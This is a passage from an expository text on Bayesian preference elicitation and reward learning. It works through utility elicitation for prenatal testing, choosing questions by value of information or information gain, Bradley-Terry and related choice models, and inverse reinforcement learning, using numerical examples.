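Suppose we set the threshold at 0.5, below the crossing point. Everyone who answers yes gets the second treatment, including patients whose utility for it is between 0.5 and 0.6, who would be better off with the first. If we move the threshold to 0.6, these patients get the first treatment and nothing changes for anyone else. They make up a tenth of all patients and would have lost 0.05 each on average, so the two questions differ in value by 0.005. A threshold above the crossing point gives the first treatment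 to some patients who would be better off with the second. In a larger problem, moving the threshold might also change which strategy is best after each answer, but switching to a better strategy can only raise the value further.

Because of the proof, the program can choose a question by checking only ties between strategies that could be best at some value of the outcome's utility, instead of infinitely many thresholds between 0 and 1. There are at most as many of these strategies as there are nodes in the decision tree, although the total number of possible strategies grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

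The assumption that utilities are independent is often unrealistic. Chajewska and colleagues note that a woman's utility for one outcome involving a baby with Down's syndrome is probably related to her utility for another. If the utilities follow a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution, the means of the others change linearly with the value of any one that is learned, so the method still works for the first question. But the answer cuts off part of the distribution, and the rest is no longer Gaussian. The program uses a Gaussian approximation to choose the next question, but uses the correct distribution to decide when to stop.

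Finding the best question is still difficult when there are very many options. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) describes the calculation as relatively practical for recommending items from a small catalogue but often unworkable for millions of items. The paper rewrites the search as a continuous optimisation problem, which standard machine-learning software can solve approximately.

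### Learning from the answer and deciding to stop

Chajewska and colleagues treat each answer as correct. If the patient says the utility is above 0.6, the program gives zero probability to every value below 0.6 and rescales the rest. A mistaken answer would therefore permanently rule out the true value.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) allows for wrong answers. A POMDP is a Markov decision process whose state the decision-maker can't observe directly. Here, that state is the person's utility function. Boutilier's main purpose was to plan several questions ahead, but the model also gives each type of question fixed probabilities of a wrong yes and a wrong no. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong in the two-treatment example. After a yes to the question about 0.6, the second treatment's mean utility is then about 0.73 instead of 0.8, and the value of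 asking falls from 0.08 to 0.054.

Fixed error rates are a simplification, since people make more mistakes when their utility is close to the threshold. But if the threshold is where two options are equally good, these mistakes also do the least harm. A patient whose utility is 0.59 loses only 0.01 by wrongly saying that it is above 0.6.

To decide when to stop, the program considers every utility function the patient might still have. For each one, it compares the strategy that would be best under that function with the strategy it is about to recommend:

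Expected loss = average over u of [EU(best strategy for u, u) − EU(recommended strategy, u)]

Before we ask any questions, recommending the first treatment has an expected loss of 0.08, because there is a 40 per cent chance that the second would have been better, by 0.2 on average. If we ask about 0.5 and hear a yes, we recommend the second treatment. There is still a 20 per cent chance that its utility is below 0.6, which would make it worse by 0.05 on average, so the expected loss is 0.01. With a threshold of 0.02, we would stop there, even though the utility could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.

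Computing this average exactly is impractical in realistic problems, so the program draws random utility functions from the current distribution, solves the decision problem for each, and averages the losses.

### The prenatal testing experiment

Chajewska and colleagues tested the method on the utilities of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study. They divided the women into five groups, learned the prior from four groups and tested the method on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested it on every group. This procedure, called five-fold cross-validation, ensures that no woman's own utilities contribute to the prior used for her.

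They ran the test for every possible age of the mother, because age affects the chance of Down's syndrome and therefore the decision. The database was too small to show how utilities vary with age, so they assumed that utilities don't depend on it. The ranges below are for different ages.

| Stopping threshold | Average questions | Fewest and most questions | Average utility loss | Largest loss |
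|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 2.3 to 3.9 | 2 and 16 | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Lower (0.02) | 5.9 to 9.0 | 3 and 16 | 0.001 to 0.015 | 0.087 |

Reaching even the lower threshold took fewer than ten yes-or-no questions on average, in a model with 108 outcomes. *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998) had presented an earlier method, developed from techniques for sorting cases into classes. That method needed many more questions to reach a loss similar to that at the higher threshold, and it gave no guarantee about how good its recommendation would be.

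The questions should also have been fairly easy to answer. On average, the threshold in the first question was 0.41 away from the woman's own indifference point, and the average distance over 20 questions was 0.21. The program chooses questions at ties between strategies, which doesn't require finding the patient's indifference point, so it can usually avoid thresholds near that point, where people make the most mistakes.

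Some recommendations were much worse than average. With the higher threshold, the largest loss was 0.28, which is as bad as exchanging a guaranteed best outcome for a gamble with a 28 per cent chance of the worst. The stopping rule limits only the average loss that the program predicts, so someone with unusual preferences could still have a large loss. But the predicted loss was usually higher than the actual loss, so the program tended to ask too many questions rather than too few.

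The experiment was also easier than a real consultation. The researchers took the answers from utilities already in the database, so the simulated patients never got tired or contradicted themselves. Chajewska and colleagues suggest that shorter interviews might lead to better decisions by reducing mistakes from fatigue. That is plausible, but testing it would require new interviews.

### Where the prior comes from

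When the interview is short, the program's estimate of a patient's utilities depends mostly on the prior, which comes from data on other people. Chajewska and Koller worked on how to learn this prior.

Their model divides the population into several types of people. Within each type, utilities follow a Gaussian distribution around a typical pattern, and elicitation adds some random error. The program infers how many women belong to each type, and which ones, by alternating between estimating each woman's probable type and re-estimating what each type is like.

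We can use a person's answer about one outcome to estimate their utilities for others. Suppose there are two equally common types of patient. The first type has a mean utility of 0.7 for one outcome and the second has a mean of 0.2, so our estimate for a new patient is 0.45. We ask her about a different outcome, and she gives an answer that 90 per cent of the first type would give and 10 per cent of the second. By Bayes' rule, she now has a 90 per cent chance of belonging to the first type. Our estimate for the outcome we didn't ask about rises to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65.

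The program also looks for structure in the utilities. Instead of storing a separate number for every outcome, it may be able to add up smaller functions that each depend on only a few of the facts. In one example from Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 27 numbers are enough to specify the utilities of all 108 outcomes. The functions can share facts, unlike the terms in an ordinary weighted sum such as the one for the car. For instance, one function might depend on pregnancy loss and the fetus's condition, and another on pregnancy loss and future pregnancy. Each type of person can have a different structure, and the program searches for the combination that best explains the data without being needlessly complicated.

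The data came from a counselling centre in San Francisco. Of the 70 women in the original study, 51 had finished the interview, and each had rated only 22 outcomes. The program treated the outcomes a woman had not rated as missing data. The women had given their ratings both with standard gambles and by marking a position on a scale. These methods are known to give very different numbers, so Chajewska and Koller analysed the two sets of ratings separately. Both times, the best model they found had three types of women with different structures. They also found links between pregnancy loss, the fetus's condition and future pregnancy that make intuitive sense.

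But 51 women are too few to establish that these three types exist, as Chajewska and Koller acknowledge. In their tests on artificial data from two known types, the program always found one type with no structure and one with the simplest possible structure when given data from 10 to 100 people, whatever the true structures were. It needed data from 1,000 to 5,000 people to get the structure right or nearly right, even with only 12 outcomes. Because learning the types takes so much data, Chajewska, Koller and Parr used a much simpler prior in their experiment, a single Gaussian with no correlations. The small numbers of questions they needed therefore didn't depend on having found the right types.

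A learned prior can also help catch errors. If a woman's answers are very unlikely under the model, the interviewer can ask more questions to check for a mistake. Chajewska and Koller also propose smoothing, which moves her estimated utilities towards those of similar women. Smoothing reduced the error in their artificial data, but the simulated people came from the same distribution as the prior. If a woman's preferences really are unusual, smoothing would make the estimate less accurate. The women in the database were also all attending a centre for prenatal diagnosis, so their preferences may differ from those of women who never considered testing.

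### Which scale should the average use?

Averaging utilities has a more basic problem that a better database wouldn't solve. As the Cardiff and Bangkok example showed, we can multiply a utility function by any positive number without changing the preferences it describes. But doing this to one of two utility functions can change their average.

Suppose we are 60 per cent sure that someone prefers an apple to a banana and 40 per cent sure that they prefer the banana. Under each hypothesis, we give the preferred fruit a utility of 1 and the other a utility of 0. The apple then has a mean utility of 0.6 and the banana 0.4, so we choose the apple.

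Now we double the second utility function, so that the banana is worth 2 if that hypothesis is correct. The banana's mean utility rises to 0.8, so we choose it, even though the probabilities and the person's preferences under each hypothesis haven't changed.

In *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility*, Boutilier (2003) studied making decisions by averaging utility twice, first over the outcomes of a decision and then over the possible utility functions. Boutilier pointed out that the resulting decisions depend on exactly how we represent each utility function, and looked for conditions under which they make sense.

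The value of information also depends on the scales. With the original scales, finding out which fruit the person prefers would raise the expected utility from 0.6 to 1, so the question is worth 0.4. After the doubling, the question is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 − 0.8 = 0.6. A stopping threshold of 0.02 therefore has no definite meaning unless something fixes the scale.

Extremum equivalence is one condition that removes the problem. Every possible utility function must have the same best outcome and the same worst outcome, and must assign them the same values, such as 1 and 0. We then can't double one function by itself, because its best outcome would have utility 2.

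The condition also gives the average a clear meaning. Suppose our two hypotheses about the fruit agree that a favourite cake is the best possible lunch and that going hungry is the worst. Under the first hypothesis, the apple is as good as a 70 per cent chance of the cake, and under the second, it is as good as a 40 per cent chance. With the 60 and 40 per cent weights, its mean utility is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58. This is the overall chance of cake in a two-stage lottery, where the first stage selects a hypothesis and the second gives either cake or hunger. We are therefore averaging probabilities of getting the same prize instead of numbers on unrelated scales.

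Chajewska, Koller and Parr measured every utility against the same best and worst outcomes, so their method meets the condition if all women agree on those two outcomes. Using death as the worst outcome makes agreement more likely, but some people consider certain health conditions worse than death. The condition also assumes that the best outcome would be equally good for the patient whichever hypothesis is correct. Standard gambles can't check this because they only compare outcomes under the patient's actual preferences.

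In the 2002 paper, Boutilier suggested that readers worried about the problem could think of the utilities as amounts of money. A dollar is the same unit under every hypothesis, but averaging dollars ignores the person's attitude to risk, which utilities were designed to capture.

Researchers need another approach when people don't know their own preferences well enough to agree on a best outcome. *Adaptive utility and trial aversion* (Houlding and Coolen, 2011) studies decisions by people who are initially unsure what they like. Someone who has never eaten a banana might think it could be their favourite food or their least favourite. To put these possibilities on one scale, we could ask them to compare "a banana, if I turn out to love bananas" with "an apple, if I turn out to love apples". The comparison would settle the scale without any agreement on the best and worst outcomes. However,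 it requires people to judge between tastes they might have, and no experiment could offer them that choice, because people can't choose their tastes.

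## Which question should be asked next, and when should questioning stop?

Chajewska, Koller and Parr's program chooses each question by estimating how much the answer would improve the decision if no more questions followed. This keeps the calculation manageable, but it can end an interview too early, because two answers are sometimes useful only together.

### Planning several questions ahead

Boutilier's 2002 POMDP model, which also allows for wrong answers, treats the whole interview as one decision problem. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. At each step the system can ask a question, which carries a penalty, or make a final decision, which ends the interview.

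Let P be the current probability distribution over utility functions. Its value, V(P), is the expected result of asking and deciding as well as possible from this point on:

V(P) = max { max over d of EU(d, P), max over q of [ −c(q) + γ Σᵣ Pr(r | q, P) V(Pᵣ) ] }

The first part is the value of stopping now. EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision *d*, which we can calculate from the mean utilities. The second part is the value of asking question *q*. Here c(q) measures the time and effort the question takes, Pr(r | q, P) is the probability of answer *r*, Pᵣ is the distribution after updating on that answer with Bayes' rule, and γ is a discount factor for delay.

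V appears on both sides of the equation, so the value of a question includes the value of any further questions that its answer makes worth asking. A one-step rule omits the value of further questions by replacing V(Pᵣ) with the value of the best immediate decision after answer *r*.

The equation also gives a stopping rule, which is to decide as soon as the best decision is worth at least as much as the best question. To use it, somebody has to choose how much utility to subtract for each question. Subtracting 0.02, for example, means that a question is as bad as a 2 per cent chance of getting the worst outcome instead of the best. That may be reasonable for choosing a restaurant, but if the worst outcome is death, almost anyone would rather answer another question.

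### When one answer is not enough

Boutilier gives an example in which following a one-step rule means asking no questions and missing a much better decision. There are seven outcomes. The person loves one pair of the first six (1 and 2, 2 and 3, and so on round to 6 and 1), and all six pairs are equally likely. The two loved outcomes have utilities between 0.9 and 1, and the other four have utilities between 0 and 0.1. Outcome 7 is a safe alternative with a utility between 0.7 and 0.8.

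There are also seven decisions. Six are risky, and each gives an equal chance of either outcome in one neighbouring pair. The seventh guarantees the safe outcome.

The risky decision that matches the person's favourite pair is worth 0.95 on average, but we don't know which one it is. Each outcome in the ring has a one in three chance of being a favourite, so its mean utility is 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.05 = 0.35. Every risky decision therefore has an expected utility of 0.35, while the safe decision is worth 0.75.

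Suppose we ask whether the utility of outcome 1 is above 0.9, and the person never makes mistakes. If the answer is yes, the favourite pair is either 1 and 2 or 6 and 1. The decision that leads to 1 or 2 is worth 0.95 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, an average of 0.725. If the answer is no, four pairs remain possible and the best risky decision is worth 0.5. We would choose the safe decision either way, so the question has no value on its own. Raising the threshold above 0.9 can bring the average of 0.725 closer to 0.75, but it always stays below 0.75. No other standard gamble changes the decision either, so under a one-step rule we would choose the safe decision immediately.

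A second question changes the result. If the answer about outcome 1 is yes, we ask about outcome 2. Another yes means the favourite pair is 1 and 2, and a no means it is 6 and 1, so either way we can choose a decision worth 0.95. If the answer about outcome 1 is no, two more questions are enough to find the pair. The plan takes 2.67 questions on average. At Boutilier's cost of 0.02 per question, it is worth about 0.90, ignoring discounting and wrong answers. It would beat the safe decision at any cost below 0.075 per question.

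The value equation is hard to solve because there are infinitely many possible distributions and infinitely many gambles to ask about. Boutilier approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function fitted before the interview. The fitting took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes, but choosing a question during the interview then took hundredths of a second.

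Boutilier called the results preliminary. The two sides of the equation differed by about 2.5 per cent on average, and the system often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions. In some runs of the seven-outcome problem, it asked about the same outcome several times even though it already had enough information to make the best decision.

Boutilier blames the rough approximation, but a shortcut in the method probably contributed. When several possibilities remain, the method calculates a question's value under each one separately and averages the results. In the example, someone who knew the favourite pair could already make a decision worth 0.95. Every question therefore gets a value of about 0.93 after the penalty for asking, even if its answer would reveal nothing about the pair. This is higher than 0.75, so the system asks a question, but the values give it little basis for choosing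 a useful one.

### Recommendations that double as questions

A question can be a choice from a list instead of a standard gamble. For example, an online shop can show a customer a few products and see which one they pick. The shop wants the list to contain something the customer will like now, but it also wants to learn what to recommend later. These aims seem to conflict, since the most revealing list might not contain the most attractive products.

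Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* that, under certain conditions, the best list to recommend is also the best question to ask in a single round.

A longer paper, *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020), includes an example with four laptops.

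| Laptop | Battery life | Speed | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.525 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.550 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.525 |

Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and the other half are travellers who care only about battery life. B and C have the highest mean utilities, but if the shop shows those two, editors will take B, travellers will take C, and each customer will get a utility of 0.6. If the shop shows A and D instead, everyone will get a utility of 1.

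The list of B and C is much better as a question, because the customer's choice reveals their type and the shop can then recommend A or D, which is worth 1. But showing A and D in the first place is worth just as much.

The proof generalises this example. We start with any list and, for each product the customer might pick, find the product in the whole shop that we would recommend next. These recommendations form a new list. A customer who sees it can take the product we would have recommended after the question, or another one that they like more. The new list is therefore at least as valuable as a recommendation as the old list was as a question, so no question can be more valuable than the best recommendation list. That list is also at least as valuable when we use it as a question, because we can always recommend the product the customer picks.

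If customers always pick their favourite, the result holds for lists of any fixed length. If they pick each inferior product with the same small probability, it holds for the best list of up to a given length. Under the logistic response model, which for two products is the Bradley-Terry model, the best recommendation list is only approximately the best question. The best recommended pair falls short of the best two-product question by at most about 0.28/γ, where γ measures how consistently customers choose (here γ is not a discount factor).

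This guarantee is weak when people choose inconsistently. In one of Viappiani and Boutilier's examples, where utilities lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 1, it allows a shortfall of 0.28, far more than the best question's value of information, which is 0.020. The best pair to recommend has a value of 0.005 when used as a question.

The result also makes the best question easier to find. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that, with 506 products, searching directly for the best question took two weeks and searching for the best recommendation list took two days. A method that starts with some list and keeps replacing it, as in the proof, took 0.05 seconds, but it can settle on a list that isn't the best.

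A shop that uses these lists doesn't need a separate stopping rule, because the customer sees good recommendations in every round and can stop when one is good enough.

Choosing between real options also avoids the problem in the seven-outcome example. Suppose the person chooses between the safe decision and the risky decision for outcomes 1 and 2. There is a one in six chance that these are the favourites, in which case the person picks the risky decision and gains 0.2. The question is therefore worth 0.033 on its own. Going through the risky decisions in turn takes 3.3 questions on average, which is slower than the planned interview but finds the same decision without any planning.

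### Reducing uncertainty instead

To calculate the value of information, we have to know the available decisions and work out the best one after each possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) point out in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* that this can take a lot of computation, and that a designer may not know in advance what the system will have to do. The usual alternative is to ask the question expected to reduce uncertainty most.

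Entropy is a standard measure of uncertainty. A yes-or-no answer that has probability *p* of being yes has an entropy of

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

This is 1 bit if the two answers are equally likely and 0 if we already know the answer. The information gain of a question is the expected fall in the entropy of our beliefs about the person's reward function. Calculating the entropy of a distribution over whole functions is difficult, so Houlsby and colleagues used an equivalent formula that needs only the entropy of the answer:

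Information gain = H(answer) − average over possible rewards of H(answer | reward)

The first term is our uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if we knew their reward function, because people sometimes answer at random. A question therefore has high information gain if we can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

Decisions don't appear in this formula. The table compares three questions in the seven-outcome example, assuming again that the person makes no mistakes.

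| Question | Information gain | One-step value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Is the utility of outcome 7 above 0.75? | 1 bit | 0 |
| Is the utility of outcome 1 above 0.9? | 0.92 bits | 0 |
| Do you prefer the safe decision or the risky one for outcomes 1 and 2? | 0.65 bits | 0.033 |

The question about outcome 7 has the highest information gain because it cuts a range of utilities in half. But the safe outcome is worth at least 0.7 whatever the answer, so the question can't help anyone choose. The question with the lowest information gain is the only one that could improve the decision immediately. The quickest plan starts with the question about outcome 1, which scores highest on neither measure.

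### Questions that people can answer

Some methods pay attention only to how well the system can predict the answer. One of them is volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced in 2017 for teaching robots. The robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. If the robot expects the person to choose the first with probability *p*, the question's score is

1 − p² − (1 − p)²

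The score reaches its maximum of 1/2 when *p* is one half.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that volume removal gives the highest possible score to a question that compares a movement with itself. It scores this high because the person is equally likely to pick either option, even though the answer reveals nothing. They argue that volume removal works in practice because the search usually settles on another question before it finds this one.

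Even when the two movements differ, the person may not be able to tell them apart. Suppose a robot knows only that its user wants it to move at some speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. It could halve the possibilities by asking whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but few people would notice the difference. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) makes the same criticism of choosing questions only by how uncertain the robot is about the answer.

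Information gain accounts for this with its second term. Suppose movement A is either better or worse than movement B by a fixed amount, and the two hypotheses are equally likely. If the amount is 0.1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts the person will pick the better movement 52 per cent of the time, and the question provides only 0.002 bits. If the amount is 3, they will pick the better movement 95 per cent of the time, and the question provides 0.72 bits. Volume removal gives both questions a score of 1/2.

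Experiments with people support the argument. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the two methods in simulations and in user studies, one of which used a physical robot. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method. Learning was significantly faster with information gain, which also led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on.

Bıyık and colleagues also give each question a cost, and their robot stops asking when no question's information gain exceeds its cost. This rule looks only one question ahead and treats every bit as equally useful. In the example of the two treatments, the choice is settled once the patient says that the second has a utility above 0.6. Asking whether it is also above 0.8 would provide another bit, so questioning would continue if that question's cost were below one bit, even though the answer couldn't change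 her treatment.

### Learning only the differences that matter

It is possible to ignore irrelevant details of the reward without calculating the best decision after every answer. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer choose a function *f* that measures how similar two reward functions are in the ways that matter. They then choose the question with the highest value of

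average over answers of [ average of f(R, R′) over pairs of rewards R and R′ drawn from the posterior ]

In other words, they look for the question whose answer will leave the plausible rewards agreeing as much as possible. For example, a robot that will work only indoors gains nothing by asking how much its owner minds it getting wet, because two rewards that differ only on this point count as the same.

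Ellis and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of this method, in which *f* depends only on how probable a reward function is. We could also set *f* to the utility that the best decision under one reward would have under the other. The result would be close to the value of information, but it would assume that the system acts on one plausible reward chosen at random instead of on the average of the plausible rewards. An earlier method based on a similar idea found the best robot movements faster than information gain did, but it needed an efficient way to compute the best movement for any reward. The measures that Ellis and colleagues tested don't need this computation because they compare the rewards themselves or the choices and rankings that the rewards predict.

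They tested three such measures on tasks where the system learns in one setting and uses the reward in another:

- **Artificial data.** The reward had 15 features, and ten of them followed a different distribution in the new setting.
- **A feeding robot.** The system asked about one model of robot arm to learn where a patient wanted the spoon, and then applied the reward to another model.
- **Online comments.** The system learned about writing quality from comments on a veterinary forum and then judged comments on a philosophy forum.

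The new method beat information gain in all three settings, by up to 85 per cent. This is good evidence that it matters where the system will use the reward. However, a program generated all the answers from a Bradley-Terry model. Even for the online comments, "writing quality" meant a random set of weights on features such as reading difficulty and sentiment, so the experiments don't measure how well the method learns what real readers like.

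On the comments, a measure based on predicting choices did better than one based on rankings, even when Ellis and colleagues judged both by the rankings. They suggest this might be because the method plans only one question ahead.

### How many comparisons are needed?

When two options differ in reward by a small amount Δ, a person under the Bradley-Terry model picks the better one with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4. After *n* independent answers, the typical random error in the share of answers favoring the better option is about 1/(2√n). This error is at least as large as the Δ/4 advantage until *n* reaches about 4/Δ², which is 400 answers for a difference of 0.1 and four times as many for a difference half that size.

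Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how to divide the answers among many pairs of language-model replies. Their aim is to identify the better reply in every pair with high probability. Many earlier methods ask about the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun also consider how far the estimated difference is from zero:

Priority = margin of error − |estimated difference|

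If the estimate for one pair of replies is 2 with a margin of error of 1.5, the priority is −0.5. We can already be confident which reply is better, even though we don't know by how much. If the estimate for a second pair is 0.1 with a margin of error of 0.4, the priority is 0.3, and we should ask about that pair again. If we chose by margin of error alone, we would ask about the first pair instead.

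They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of answers needed. For example, *d* unrelated pairs might all have a reward difference of 1, except for one with a much smaller difference, ε. A rule based only on the margin of error spreads its questions almost evenly, so it needs a number of answers proportional to d/ε². The new rule stops asking about the easy pairs early and needs only d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

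Zhao and Jun also analyse a more elaborate algorithm and prove a lower bound on the number of answers any reliable method needs. The main term in the number of answers their algorithm needs matches this bound up to logarithms and a constant factor. That factor depends on the largest reward difference between two replies, and grows about sevenfold if the difference rises from 3 to 5.

They tested the simpler rule on comparisons that people had made for Anthropic, training only the last layer of a reward model. Over 50 runs, this model predicted unseen comparisons more accurately than models trained on questions chosen in five other ways. It was also better at picking one of eight language model replies, as scored by two other reward models, although some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

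Zhao and Jun look for nearly tied pairs, whereas Bıyık and colleagues try to avoid them, mostly because their goals differ. If every pair must be in the right order, the near-ties need the most answers. But when the purpose is to choose a good reply, a mistake about a near-tie does little harm. In the example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 answers go to a single pair in which the wrong choice would lose only 0.1, compared with 1 for each of the others. A system that weighed the value of information against a realistic cost for each answer might leave that pair unresolved.

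Zhao and Jun aim to order every pair correctly because a reward model has to compare the quality of all replies, not just identify the best one. They do not determine how much the reward model's accuracy improves the language model that developers train with it.

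## How did questions about utilities become comparisons of behaviour?

The women in the prenatal testing study answered questions about single outcomes, many of them posed as gambles. People who help train a reward model say which of two replies, or which of two clips of a robot, is better. Comparisons replaced gambles, and sequences of actions replaced single decisions. Different groups of researchers made these two changes, often without citing one another.

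### Models of choice

Psychologists studied comparisons long before anyone wanted to train a machine on them. In 1927 Louis Thurstone proposed a way to measure things that have no physical scale, such as how serious people consider a crime. In Thurstone's model, a person who considers an option forms an impression equal to its true value plus a random error, and chooses the option with the higher impression. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

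P(person chooses A) = Φ( (u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 σ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than *z*. With σ = 1, a gap of 1 gives a 0.76 chance of choosing the better option, close to the 0.73 of the Bradley-Terry model.

In 1952, the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model that gives each option a positive strength. An option's chance of beating another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths, so an option with strength 3 beats one with strength 1 three times in four. If we write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a reward, we get the logistic formula that RLHF uses.

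In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same rule from an axiom, which holds that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options doesn't depend on what else is available. The axiom also covers longer lists:

P(person chooses A from a list) = e^r(A) / (sum of e^r(B) over every option B on the list)

The usual counterexample to Luce's formula is a commuter who is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the formula gives each option a one in three chance, so the chance of driving falls from a half to a third. We would expect it to stay at a half, with the two buses sharing the other half. The problem doesn't arise when people see only two options at a time.

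The economist Daniel McFadden returned to Thurstone's random errors in 1974 and showed which error distribution leads to Luce's formula. In McFadden's version, the errors can also represent things the researcher hasn't measured, such as how far a commuter lives from the bus stop. Repeating a question to Thurstone's person provides new evidence because the answer might change, but a commuter with a long walk to the bus stop will give the same answer every time, so asking again adds no evidence.

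### From separate options to a preference function

If each option has its own separate value, we learn nothing from comparing A with B about an option C that nobody has compared with anything. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, dealt with this by learning a function that computes any option's value from its features.

Chu and Ghahramani's prior is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. We specify it with a rule for how strongly the values of two options are correlated. In one of their rules, the correlation is close to 1 for options with similar features and falls towards 0 as the features differ more. They combined this prior with a response model of the same form as Thurstone's.

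For example, suppose a diner chooses restaurant A over restaurant B. If each restaurant's value has a prior variance of 1 and σ is also 1, the probability that the diner would choose A over B again rises from 0.5 to 0.67. Restaurant C is new but resembles A, and their values have a correlation of 0.8. The probability that the diner would choose C over B rises to 0.65. Even for a restaurant unrelated to the other two, the probability rises to 0.58, because the diner has already rejected B once.

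With many comparisons, the posterior has no simple formula. Chu and Ghahramani found the most probable function, which is fairly easy because the posterior has a single peak, and approximated the posterior by a Gaussian centred there. They also used the comparisons to estimate how much noise there was and how distance affected the correlation. Computing time depends mainly on the number of distinct options, so a thousand comparisons among a hundred options take little longer than two hundred.

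The method predicted unseen comparisons significantly better than a rival based on support vector machines, a standard classification technique, on three of five datasets. On data about computer performance, it got 12.1 per cent of pairs wrong after training on 500 comparisons, while the rival got 15.3 per cent wrong. Chu and Ghahramani created the comparisons from numerical data, treating the item with the higher number as the preferred one, rather than collecting human preferences.

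They suggested choosing the next comparison by its expected information gain, and Houlsby and colleagues later made this practical. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) builds on both papers and extends the approach to people who can't distinguish similar options or who have several conflicting utilities.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The move to sequences of actions began in 1998, when Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning, which is to recover a reward function from an agent's behaviour, given what the agent senses and a model of its environment. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gave driving as an example of where this would help, because a driver can demonstrate how to balance competing aims that are hard to write down as a formula.

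The can-collecting robot shows how little a demonstration may reveal. Suppose we watch the robot search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. We know everything about its reward except the penalty *x* for needing a rescue, and we assume that it acts optimally. With the earlier numbers, recharging on a low battery is better than searching by

0.3x − 0.24

so the penalty must be at least about 0.81. It could be 3 or 3,000, and the robot would behave in the same way. If we knew nothing about the rewards, they could also all be zero, which would make every policy optimal.

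Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of reward functions that make a given policy optimal and proposed ways to choose among them. Their linear program limits the size of the rewards and chooses them to maximise the demonstrated action's advantage over the next best action, minus an amount proportional to the rewards' size. In our example, the advantage grows by 0.3 for every extra point of penalty. If the amount subtracted is less than 0.3 per point, the program picks the largest penalty allowed, and if it is more, it picks 0.81. The answer therefore depends on settings unrelated to what the robot did.

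### Behaviour as evidence

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), kept all the plausible rewards and gave each a probability. They assumed that the demonstrator is more likely to choose actions with higher long-run value:

P(action a in state s, given reward R) ∝ e^(α Q*(s, a, R))

Q* is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from taking action *a* and then acting optimally, and α measures how reliably the demonstrator chooses good actions. With two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry formula with αQ* in place of the rewards.

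Suppose the robot's penalty is equally likely to be 3 or 10, and α is 1. If we consider only searching and recharging, the robot would recharge on a low battery 66 per cent of the time under the first hypothesis and 94 per cent under the second. If it recharges ten times out of ten, the probability that the penalty is 10 rises from 0.5 to 0.97. The Bayesian method can distinguish between two rewards that both make recharging optimal because it treats consistent behaviour as a sign of a strong preference. But this depends on α. With α = 10, we would expect the robot to recharge almost every time under either hypothesis, so we would learn very little from the ten observations.

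The prior can include other knowledge about the task. In many problems, only a few states matter, so a designer might use a prior that puts most rewards near zero. For an adventure game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations tend to have similar rewards, and it worked better than priors that treated each situation separately. They also proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a special case of their method. When the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a prior that favours values near zero.

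To decide how to act, we can average the rewards. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, each multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later visits discounted. Starting with a high battery, the cautious robot searches 9.17 discounted times and recharges 0.83 times, so its value is 9.17 × 2 + 0.83 × 0 = 18.3. These visit counts don't depend on the rewards, so the best policy for the average reward has the lowest expected loss, by the same argument Chajewska, Koller and Parr made for using a patient's mean utilities.

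Ramachandran and Amir drew sample rewards from the posterior and averaged them. On random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, this recovered the rewards and good policies much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did. They kept the test reasonably fair by using simulated demonstrators that didn't follow the response model exactly. One hadn't finished learning the task, and another planned only a limited number of steps ahead.

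Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, made the connection to preference elicitation explicit. They treated the demonstrator as a decision-maker whose utility is the discounted sum of rewards, and each action as evidence about that utility. They inferred the demonstrator's reliability, α, along with the reward instead of setting it in advance.

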